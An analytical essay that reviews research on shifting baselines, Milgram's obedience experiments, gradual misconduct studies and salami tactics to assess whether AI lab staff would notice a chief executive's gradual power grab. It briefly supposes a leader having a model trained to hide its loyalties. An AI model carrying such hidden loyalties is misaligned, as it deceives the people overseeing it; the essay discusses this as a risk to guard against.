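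Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because it no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather and found that extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure. Lab staff may not have even a worse mood to alert them, because a chief executive's growing authority need not make anyone's working day worse.

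Moore and colleagues also applied their baseline to climate projections for a century of high emissions. The United States became far hotter than in 1981–2010, but the average year was only slightly warmer than people would have come to expect, and 26% of years were cooler. In the model above, steady change likewise produces a small and roughly constant gap.

It is hard to say how quickly a baseline like this would move in an office. If staff took several years to adjust, their baselines would not move far during an 18-month power grab, and they would see nearly all of it. But people experience late March only once a year, so five years is about five exposures. An employee who works under a new approval rule every day might get used to it within weeks.

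Tweets also reflect what people find worth mentioning, so someone who never tweets about warm winters may still know that winters used to be colder. Moore and colleagues looked only at average temperatures, and they caution that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab would be a sudden event such as the dismissal of the whole board.

### Yes-or-no records

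How a record is presented can make the same gradual change easier or harder to notice. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) tested this with climate data. One of the researchers had noticed that residents of Princeton, New Jersey, who had seen no dramatic climate disasters, felt the loss of skating on the local lake, which had stopped freezing over.

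*Informing the Boiling Frog* describes a main experiment in which more than 700 people saw a graph of a fictional town's history. Some saw its winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. The result held with real data.

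A follow-up with about 400 people suggested a reason. Those who saw the yes-or-no record were more likely to think there had been a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this an illusion, because the underlying change was gradual.

A lab's staff could keep a similar record by noting each month whether any one person could change a model's training without a second approval. This would give them something like a breakpoint even if the leaders had avoided creating one. However, a yes-or-no record misses any change that doesn't alter the answer, such as a fall from ten approvers to two. The participants also had no stake in the town and saw the whole history on one graph, which employees seldom have. Liu and colleagues measured how large people thought the change was, not whether they would act on it.

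### Concepts that widen as their instances become rare

The best-known experiments on shifting standards found people becoming stricter, whereas Premise 2 suggests that staff will become more tolerant over time. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For half the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In later versions, other students did the same even when researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or offered $10 to the most consistent participants.

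The effect also appeared in ethical judgments. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposed experiments. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead.

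A leader who carefully avoided any flagrant abuse might therefore find staff objecting to smaller and smaller things, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But overreach would presumably become more common during a power grab. Levari and colleagues tested an increase of this kind in one study by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. The students' idea of blue narrowed, and they rejected dots they had earlier accepted as blue. This is the result that supports premise 2, and it comes from 22 students judging the color of dots. The ethics experiment did not test what happens when unethical proposals become more common.

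In another of the studies, the researchers reduced the share of blue dots gradually for some students and abruptly for others. They found no significant difference in how far the students' standards moved, though with only 37 students in three groups, they could easily have missed a modest one. Still, the result fits the model, in which people also get used to a large jump if it lasts. Small steps would help a leader avoid the initial alarm, but people might eventually accept the change even if it came all at once.

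The direction of the shift also depends on whether anyone tells people when they are wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare, as in the original study. When they learned after every dot whether their answer was correct, they called fewer dots blue. This is probably because most mistakes are false alarms when blue dots are rare, and people who hear about their false alarms become more cautious. People changed how blue a dot had to be before they called it blue, while their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

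Judging dots takes half a second and carries no risk, so the result may not apply to an employee deciding whether to question a decision by the chief executive. If it does, it matters who gives the feedback. The researchers decided which dots counted as blue in the experiment, but an employee who raises a concern usually learns from a manager whether it was justified, and managers answer to the leaders whose conduct is in question.

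## Obedience by small steps in Milgram's experiments

Premise 4 is that accepting earlier steps makes later ones harder to refuse. This is a claim about incremental obedience, in which people comply with a severe demand after a series of gradually increasing ones. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, run in Connecticut in 1961 and 1962, are better evidence about whether people resist escalation than about whether they recognize it, because he did not hide the escalation from participants.

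### The 1963 experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes the first version of the experiment that Milgram published. He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man drew lots with an accountant who was secretly working for Milgram, and the draw was rigged so that the volunteer was always the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

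The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and gave him a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450 volts in steps of 15, with labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The generator was fake, but every teacher received a real 45-volt sample shock beforehand. The learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four fixed prods in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the experimenter stopped the session.

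Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1% of people would.

Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. They had to announce each voltage aloud, and afterwards they rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale. Unlike the employee in the moving-baseline model, who loses track of how far things have gone, these men could see this on the panel. It is less certain that they thought the experiment was illegitimate, since a researcher at a respected university assured them that the shocks did no permanent damage.

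People are poor judges of whether they would refuse orders. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) described the experiment to 564 Poles. On average, they expected to stop at 102 volts themselves and thought a typical person would stop at 182. Those who already knew Milgram's results expected more obedience from other people but not from themselves. A lab would therefore learn little by asking its staff whether they would refuse to help with a power grab.

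### Gilbert's argument and the foot in the door

In 1981 the psychologist Stephen Gilbert argued that the graduated switches helped to produce this obedience. A 15-volt shock does little more than signal a wrong answer, so the teacher has no reason to refuse it. By the time the shocks are plainly painful, he has agreed to the procedure and pressed many switches. The equal steps then leave him no clear point at which to stop, because refusing to give 210 volts would mean explaining why 195 was acceptable. Each step is also a smaller proportional increase than the one before, falling from 100% at the second switch to 3% at the last.

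Milgram's teachers also practiced complying before the main test. In a warm-up, they gave seven shocks, reaching 105 volts, and then started again at 15 volts.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, describe Gilbert's idea as a "multiple foot-in-the-door". The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency of people who have granted a small request to grant a larger one. In the classic demonstration, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in California with a few questions about household products, and three days later asked them to let five or six men go through their cupboards for two hours. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had not been called before. In a second experiment, they asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% did when the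 researchers had earlier asked them to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

Each of those groups had fewer than 40 people, and later research found a much smaller effect. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the studies in 1983, the average effect was weak, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger's 1999 review found that the technique works best when people actually carry out the first request and the second continues it, as in Milgram's procedure.

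A large first request can make people less likely to agree to a later one. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), 52% of people agreed to answer 30 survey questions after an earlier small request, compared with 33% of those who had received no earlier request and 22% of those who had first received a large one. A leader who asked for too much at the start might find staff less cooperative afterwards.

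The participants in the foot-in-the-door experiments weren't doing anything they thought was wrong. The experiments show that people become somewhat more willing to do favours, but premise 4 holds only if people become more willing to act against their conscience.

### The points at which people refused

All 14 of the men who defied Milgram in the 1963 experiment stopped when the learner first pounded on the wall or later. Five gave the 300-volt shock and refused to continue, four more stopped after the next shock, and the other five stopped by 375 volts.

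In most later versions the learner cried out in pain, and at 150 volts he first demanded to be let out. Dominic Packer's 2008 analysis of eight versions found that people were more likely to refuse at 150 volts than at any other point. Versions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at other voltages. The learner's growing expressions of pain had no such effect. Although the voltage rose in equal steps, the learner created a breakpoint when he withdrew his consent.

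The printed labels were much less effective. None of the men in the 1963 experiment refused as the labels changed from "Slight" to "Moderate", "Strong", "Very Strong" and "Intense", and only one refused at the first switch marked "Danger: Severe Shock". The change from "Intense" to "Extreme Intensity" came at the same point as the pounding, so it may have contributed to the first five refusals. If lab staff behave similarly, a written threshold may do little unless somebody objects when the company crosses it.

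A breakpoint may also affect how soon people refuse without affecting how many refuse. The learner first protested at 300 volts in the 1963 version and much earlier in the version with cries of pain, but 26 of 40 people gave every shock in the 1963 version and 25 of 40 did in the other.

People who passed the 150-volt point usually kept going. By Burger's count, 33 of 40 people in one of Milgram's best-known versions passed that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to 450 volts. Each acceptance may have made the next more likely, which would support premise 4. But the seven people most inclined to refuse had already left, so the 33 who remained might have been equally obedient if they had started at 165 volts. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to give some people the small steps and others a large demand at once.

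### Testing the small steps directly

Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb made this comparison in *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks* (2016). They used a shortened procedure with ten switches, ending at 150 volts, which Burger had introduced for ethical reasons. The experimenter had some participants work their way up and asked others for a serious shock straight away. If Gilbert was right, the second group should have refused more often, but the experiment did not establish this. A year later, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Dolinski cited the experiment when they wrote that Gilbert's interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". They tested Gilbert's interpretation twice more in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2020), and by 2025 they were defending Milgram's own explanation instead.

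This is a serious problem for premise 4, because its most famous evidence has never isolated the effect of small steps, but it does not refute the premise. The shortened procedure covers only the first third of Milgram's scale, and most people will go that far. In an early Polish replication described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% of 80 participants pressed the tenth switch, which is 150 volts. People who will give 150 volts straight away do not need small steps to reach that level, but they might need them to reach 450.

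The Polish experiments also leave out the most important breakpoint, because the learner cries out but never demands to be released. A psychologist named Gibson criticised this omission in IBTimes UK's *Would you unwillingly deliver a painful electric shock to another person*. Burger's replication kept the demand. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a summary of replication research, 70% of his participants were prepared to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. The Polish figure of 90% counts people who pressed the 150-volt switch, whereas Burger's counts those willing to continue after hearing the learner's response.

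Repeated demands can provoke resistance. In a study of 600 university students, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo found that people were more likely to disobey an unjust authority who made two demanding requests than one who made a single request. This shows that an earlier demand doesn't always make people more likely to comply with the next, although the study didn't test small steps, since both requests were substantial. Experiments on cheating and bribery can also test small steps.

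### Why the same switches produced such different results

The two-thirds obedience rate that made Milgram famous comes from a few of his 23 experimental conditions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 conditions in which obedience meant going to 450 volts. Of 740 participants, 43.6% did so. This is not the obedience rate of people in general, because it depends on which versions Milgram chose to run and how many people he put in each. The differences between versions are more informative:

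| What happened in this version | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Standard version, with the learner crying out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The experimenter left and gave recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
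| The experimenter left after telling the participant to continue | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

All these versions used the same generator, with the same 15-volt steps, so small steps cannot explain why nearly everyone obeyed in one version and almost nobody did in another. Small steps may still have been necessary for the high rates, since none of these versions removed them, but an authority also had to tell people to increase the voltage. People who chose the voltage themselves could have raised it just as gradually, and 39 of 40 did not go to the end.

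For premise 4, this means gradual change is less dangerous on its own than when someone presses for each step. A leader could not rely on staff to keep taking further steps unprompted just because they had accepted the first ones.

### Rival explanations

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels fully responsible. After the experiments, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) point out in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that the fully obedient assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. That fits the theory poorly, though people who have just hurt someone may judge their responsibility differently than they did at the time.

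The prods also raise a difficulty for the idea that participants saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter's will. Such people should have obeyed an order most readily, but the fourth prod, a plain order, always led to refusal, while the first three, which sound like requests, often worked. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command, and that the fourth prod broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked.

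The theory of engaged followership holds that people obey because they believe in what the authority is doing. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that tyranny may depend on followers identifying with authorities who present vicious acts as virtuous. If they are right, employees' belief in the company's mission would matter more to a lab leader than escalating in small steps. Experimental support is mixed. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told participants in an online version of Milgram's experiment that they were advancing either neuroscience or social science. The neuroscience group, whose work sounded more like real science, completed more trials in two studies but not in a third.

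In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in obedience when they described the study as marketing rather than science, or when they ran it somewhere other than a university. Obedience in their shortened version of the experiment was close to the level Milgram found. A noble purpose may help a leader win obedience, but people can apparently be highly obedient for a commercial purpose too.

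People may also continue because they dread an open confrontation. Milgram noted that participants feared seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off to the experimenter's face. In 2024, Raphaël Künstler divided Milgram's conditions by whether participants had to defy the experimenter openly in order to stop. On average, 54.61% finished in conditions where stopping required open defiance, compared with 11.25% in the others. The gap is very large, though it probably overstates the effect of confrontation, because Künstler sorted the conditions long after the experiments and they differed in other ways too. If dread of confrontation keeps people going, small steps might work without changing anyone's beliefs, because each one lets a reluctant person put off the confrontation a little longer.

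Some participants may have continued because they did not believe the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all the men in the 1963 experiment were convinced. But in 2019, Gina Perry and colleagues found from an unpublished analysis in Milgram's archive that many participants across the programme had doubts, and that those who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to refuse. Lönnqvist (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that Milgram built the pessimistic moral into the experiments, citing this work and evidence that he repeatedly adjusted his procedure to get high obedience.

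Disbelief is especially damaging to premise 4, since someone who keeps pressing switches because he thinks the learner is an actor has not taken small steps toward cruelty. However, people who obeyed had a reason to say afterwards that they had never been fooled, and disbelief does not easily explain why participants sweated and trembled.

These explanations can all be partly right. Grzyb and Dolinski describe the participant as torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to disappoint the experimenter. In their 2025 experiment on teaching, they tried to strengthen the reluctance to hurt the learner by having some participants teach him for about eight minutes before testing him, while others only tested him. In the teaching group, 9 of 40 people refused before the end, compared with 4 of 40 in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but the teaching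 group needed significantly more prods.

### What an AI company shares with the laboratory

An AI company has several of the features that went with high obedience. Its leaders have legitimate authority and tell people what to do, and most employees work at some distance from any harm. The closest match is the version in which the participant read out the words while somebody else pressed the switches, where 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. An engineer who prepares data or approves an access request is in a similar position to those participants.

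When Milgram's participants refused to go on, it was most often after the learner pounded on the wall. Lab staff would also hear no such protest, because the people who stood to lose from a power grab would be outside the company and might not know about it.

Lab employees, however, have more time than Milgram's participants, who faced a strange situation and one decision after another in a single session. An employee can usually go home, read the company's rules or talk to a lawyer before agreeing to something. But over that longer period, their sense of what is normal can also shift.

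Colleagues may also influence whether employees obey. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell from 25 of 40 participants to 4 when two fellow teachers refused, but rose only to 29 when two urged the participant on. If this held in a company, a few people who objected openly would affect obedience more than an equal number who went along. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also found that people were more likely to defy authority when other rebels were close by, but in Burger's replication, according to FORRT, seeing another person refuse made no difference. Colleagues can object only if they know what is happening, and leaders who feared objections could restrict who knew.

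Much of a lab's work happens by message, without a manager in the room. In a recent experiment with 160 people, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), closeness to the authority increased obedience, which agrees with Milgram's finding that obedience fell when the experimenter left. An employee can also avoid a confrontation by stalling or quietly asking for another assignment. This might slow a power grab, but it wouldn't warn anyone else.

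Milgram's volunteers kept their $4.50 whatever they did, but a researcher who refuses an order may lose a very large salary and the chance to work in the field. The prospect of living under whatever power the leader gained might not make staff more likely to resist. When Grzyb and Dolinski told participants that they would later swap places with the learner, 18 of 20 still pressed all ten switches, compared with 17 of the 20 who expected no swap.

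Companies could make refusal easier. In Sankowska-Nazarewicz's interview *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb says he would like to give participants a red button to end the session. He thinks the vast majority would then have no trouble stopping. His participants already knew they could leave, and had signed a form saying so, but few left. A lab's equivalent would be a standard way to decline a task without arguing with the person who assigned it. Nobody has tested whether either measure would work. Grzyb also says that personality tests did not predict who would refuse, and that those who withdrew early had often needed to stand up to someone in the past.

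The biggest difference may be that a single participant pressed all 30 of Milgram's switches, while the steps of a power grab in a lab could be split among 30 people who each approved only one. These people would have no earlier approvals to justify, so premise 4 would hardly apply, but they also would not have seen the steps escalate.

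## Whether people overlook gradual misconduct by others

Milgram's volunteers pressed the switches themselves, but most lab employees would be watching their leaders or approving small requests from them. It therefore matters whether people notice when someone else's conduct slowly gets worse. Psychologists use "slippery slope" both for the failure to notice this and for the claim that people who commit small wrongs go on to commit larger ones.

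The claim that people overlook gradual misconduct by others bears on premise 2, that staff judge each step against recent practice. The claim about a person's own conduct bears on premise 4, that accepting earlier steps makes later ones harder to refuse. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an honest accountant might not notice a client's books getting worse, and an embezzler might know how much his thefts had grown.

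### The penny-jar experiments

The best-known evidence that people overlook gradual misconduct comes from four experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), though one of the two researchers no longer believes them. The experiments asked people to audit other people's guesses. In the first, 76 people, mostly students, saw 16 photographs of jars of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. But a computer checked one estimate in ten at random, and anyone who had approved an inaccurate one lost $5.

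Every jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed close to $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups saw identical estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of these inflated estimates, and the sudden group approved 24%.

Gino and Bazerman reported the same pattern in three more experiments:

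| Experiment | How approvers earned money | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (76 people) | A share of each estimate approved, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (74 people) | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (148 people), first half | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 (65 people) | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

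The figures for the second experiment cover only the first two rounds at $14.

In these results, pay mattered about as much as gradual change. In the third experiment, people who earned more by approving accepted 32% of the estimates after a sudden jump, and people on a fixed fee accepted 31% after a gradual rise. The pay mostly rewarded people for approving estimates they were unsure about. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, but if the estimate was false, approving it also carried a one-in-ten risk of a $5 fine, an average loss of 50 cents. Someone who was sure the estimate was false could therefore expect to gain only about six cents by approving it.

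It is less clear that the gradual group failed to notice the inflation. In the second experiment, participants made their own estimates in the last four rounds and earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the sudden group, but both were well below $14. A person who thought a jar held $11.14 would have considered $14 about 26% too high, well outside the limit on the statement. Some participants may have come to believe the jars held much more and approved honestly, but the average suggests that others doubted the figures and signed anyway.

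Gino and Bazerman had other reasons for thinking that people did not notice gradual misconduct. The gradual group decided faster, in 5.6 seconds on average compared with 7.4. They also produced fewer words like "cheat" when asked to complete fragments such as "CH _ _ _". Both results are consistent with the gradual group seeing no ethical question. But the difference in speed could also arise because people take longer to think about a startling number, even one that raises no ethical question.

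Reluctance to contradict earlier signatures could also have raised the gradual group's approval rate, even if everybody had noticed the rise in the estimates. The estimates that group saw were more than 10% too high from the fourth round, so a participant could have signed seven false statements before the sudden group saw its first.

Approval rose in both groups once the estimates levelled off. In the sudden group, it rose from 3% in the round of the jump to 37% five rounds later. The moving-baseline model predicts something similar, because the gap between the estimates and the baseline closes once the estimates stop changing. Participants may also have begun to doubt their own eyesight, since nobody told them whether their decisions were right.

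### The failed replication and Gino's standing

In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the data behind their joint papers. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of replication attempts, lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones.

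Bazerman's statement does not give the number of participants or the size of any difference between the groups, so readers cannot tell whether the effect is absent or only much smaller than the 28 percentage points in the first experiment. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

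Harvard has found misconduct in other work by Gino. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) describes how Simmons and his fellow bloggers at Data Colada alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies she had co-written. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal investigation found that her research on lying and cheating was based on falsified data. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025.

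Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard. A federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims in November 2026 but did not decide whether she had committed research misconduct, as Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims*. Later that month she asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending.

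None of this shows that anyone fabricated the penny-jar data. The papers at issue date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026). The failed replication is still reason enough not to rely on the 2009 result. Other researchers had already built on it, including Hartson and Sherman (2012), who cited the paper among works that blame gradual escalation for much of the misconduct by corporate executives.

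### Whether people slide into worse misconduct themselves

Other researchers have studied people's own conduct, with mixed results. In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated more when the rewards for cheating rose gradually than when they rose all at once. They ran four experiments, one with 73 students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

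Welsh and colleagues attributed the result to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people convince themselves that their usual standards do not apply. People can easily excuse a small infraction, and they can then reuse the excuse for the next one. Welsh and colleagues also found that people were less likely to progress to worse misconduct when they were thinking about duties and avoiding mistakes.

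Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, also used jars of pennies, but their participants did the lying. Each participant advised a partner on how much a jar held, and the researchers varied who would profit from an exaggeration. Participants' lies grew larger with repetition when they themselves profited, but not when only the partner profited at their expense. Brain scans of some participants showed a weakening response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The more the response weakened from one lie to the next, the larger the next lie tended to be.

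That pattern is close to what premise 4 requires, although nobody pressed Garrett's participants to lie. Some of the growth might instead come from the "cheat-at-the-end effect", which *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses alongside the slippery slope. In this effect, people become more likely to cheat as their opportunities run out. That would also increase dishonesty late in an experiment, and only where dishonesty was rewarded.

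The same paper's six experiments suggest that people who cheat repeatedly can come to do so continuously. This danger differs from escalation, since an employee who routinely approves requests without reading them need not approve worse ones over time. The paper lists gradual change among the factors that may encourage moral disengagement but cites only Welsh and colleagues for it, which suggests that there is little direct evidence.

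Some well-known fraudsters say they slid into fraud gradually. Bazerman's book *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025) quotes the memoir of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who admitted inventing data. Stapel says he began by discarding inconvenient results, then one day "changed an unexpected 2 into a 4", and eventually made up whole studies. This account is fairly flattering to him because it includes no moment at which he decided to become a fraudster. People close to the case told Bazerman there is evidence that the fraud began earlier than Stapel claims, perhaps with his dissertation.

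Bribery experiments gave the opposite result from the cheating experiments. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017), participants played a game in which they competed for a contract and could bribe the official awarding it. Some could offer a severe bribe straight away, while others reached that choice through a smaller form of corruption. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when participants could offer it straight away.

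The 4.82 figure is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean people were 4.82 times as likely to bribe. If 20% of the gradual group had offered the severe bribe, for example, the same ratio would imply about 55% in the other group, which is still a large difference. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, an account of the research for a general audience, Jacobs presents the four experiments as a challenge to the belief that breaking a small rule gives people licence to break a bigger one.

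### Why small steps might help in one case and hinder in another

The cheating and bribery results may be compatible, because "gradual" meant different things in the two sets of experiments. Welsh's students faced the same kind of temptation in every round, for more money each time. A student who had decided that a little cheating was harmless did not need a new excuse when the reward increased. Köbis's participants went from a minor form of corruption to a severe one, which is closer to a breakpoint.

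A person who goes straight to a severe bribe also has to justify himself only once. Someone who starts with a small favour has to justify both the favour and the later bribe, and deciding on the favour may make him think about what it could lead to. If this is right, small steps make misconduct easier when the same excuse covers each step, and harder when each step needs a new one.

A power grab could include steps of both kinds. An employee who has agreed that the chief executive may approve $1 million of computing without asking the board can use the same reasoning to agree to $2 million, but not to agree to train a model to hide its loyalties.

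In Garrett's experiment, lies grew only when the liar profited. An engineer who gives the chief executive extra access to a model may get nothing for it, so this finding gives little reason to expect him to escalate. It gives more reason to expect escalation from the leader, or from a senior manager who has a large shareholding or has been promised a place in the leader's inner circle. These experiments may therefore be better evidence of how a leader comes to want illegitimate power than of why the staff go along with it.

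If leaders behave like Köbis's participants, some of them will not escalate gradually. A chief executive who would never have started with a minor abuse might take a drastic step when a single opportunity appeared. Staff would then face an abrupt change, which, according to premise 2, is the kind they are most likely to notice.

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that one of them is wrong. Research on dishonesty has a poor record, and the penny-jar paper is only one example. *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined statistical results from 99 articles and concluded that many would probably not replicate. Both the cheating result and the bribery result are tentative until other teams have repeated them.

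### Employees watching their leaders

Once the penny-jar paper is discounted, this literature offers no reliable direct evidence that people overlook misconduct because it grows slowly. The experiments by Welsh, Garrett and Köbis do not provide it, because their participants were deciding how to act themselves. Research on unusual weather and on judging coloured dots still indirectly supports Premise 2. The failed replication of one experiment with pennies does not count heavily against the premise, since an effect that is absent over 16 rounds in a laboratory could still appear over two years in an office.

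Even if the original result had held up, it would have applied poorly to changes that lab staff can check against a written rule. Participants had to estimate how much money was in a jar, which is hard to do by eye, and they had only photographs and a few practice rounds to go on. The penny-jar task is more like matters of judgement, such as how much secrecy around a project is reasonable.

The participants were also judging numbers, and nobody told them whether an estimate came from another participant or from the experimenter. Employees know whose conduct they are judging, which could make them more alert, because people draw conclusions about character from a single bad act. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, found that observers expect someone who has done one immoral thing to do worse things later. A leader whose first steps were slightly but visibly wrong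 might therefore put staff on their guard. He would do better to begin with entirely defensible steps, which would involve no misconduct for staff to overlook.

Knowing the person can also make people less alert. Stapel's colleagues were not looking for fraud, so they did not need to get used to it gradually. "Nobody ever checked my work," he wrote. "They trusted me." If lab staff trust their chief executive as much as that, the executive may not need to divide a power grab into small steps, and comparing each step with the company's original rules will help only if somebody is willing to do it.

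## Unplanned drift and escalation designed by leaders

NASA engineers grew comfortable with damaged seals without anyone planning it, whereas Milgram chose the size of every step on his shock generator. Lab staff could face either kind of gradual change, and a response that corrects one may be useless against the other.

Drift is gradual change in practice that nobody planned. Engineered escalation is gradual change that leaders divide into small steps to avoid opposition. Because the definition includes this motive, it excludes staged releases, where a lab gives a new model to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone, to catch faults. The lab can publish the whole schedule for such a release on the first day.

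In the mixed case, leaders exploit drift they did not start. Suppose managers stop asking for a second signature on changes to a model's training because a release is late, and nobody brings the rule back. A year later the chief executive realises he could alter the model with one engineer's help, and he chooses not to restore the rule. He has taken no step that anyone could object to. A leader who began with moderate aims could easily start a power grab this way.

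| | Drift | Exploited drift | Engineered escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nobody is aiming at the outcome | A leader adopts the aim after the change has begun | A leader has the aim first and chooses the steps |
| Knowledge | Leaders may not know how far things have moved | Leaders know, and staff may not | Leaders know, and staff see only the steps |
| Concealment | None, though division of labour may hide the total | Leaders need only keep quiet | Leaders hide the aim, or the link between steps |

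An employee usually sees the step and the official reason for it, and both can be the same in all three cases. Suppose, for illustration, that he puts the chance of engineered escalation at 2%. A memo citing security is equally likely either way, so it should leave his estimate at 2%. If he asks for the old rule back and managers refuse, as they do in, say, 40% of innocent cases and 90% of engineered ones, his estimate should rise only to about 4%. If he instead finds that someone altered a record to hide the change from the board, and this happens in 1% of innocent cases and half of engineered ones, his estimate should rise from 2% to about 50%. He can learn far more from evidence of concealment than from the steps themselves, but few employees are in a position to find it.

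### Salami tactics

The best-known theory of deliberate small steps, salami tactics, gets its name from a comparison attributed to Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on territorial expansion, Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." Each group they abandoned left fewer opponents to resist the next cut.

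The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An intruder can start "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and expand from there. His example, which the blog Athenarium quotes, is a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

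These parents can see the child the whole time, but they let each move pass because it is not worth a fight. Schelling similarly writes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, that many territories are "just not worth a war." Salami tactics can therefore defeat people whose baselines have not moved.

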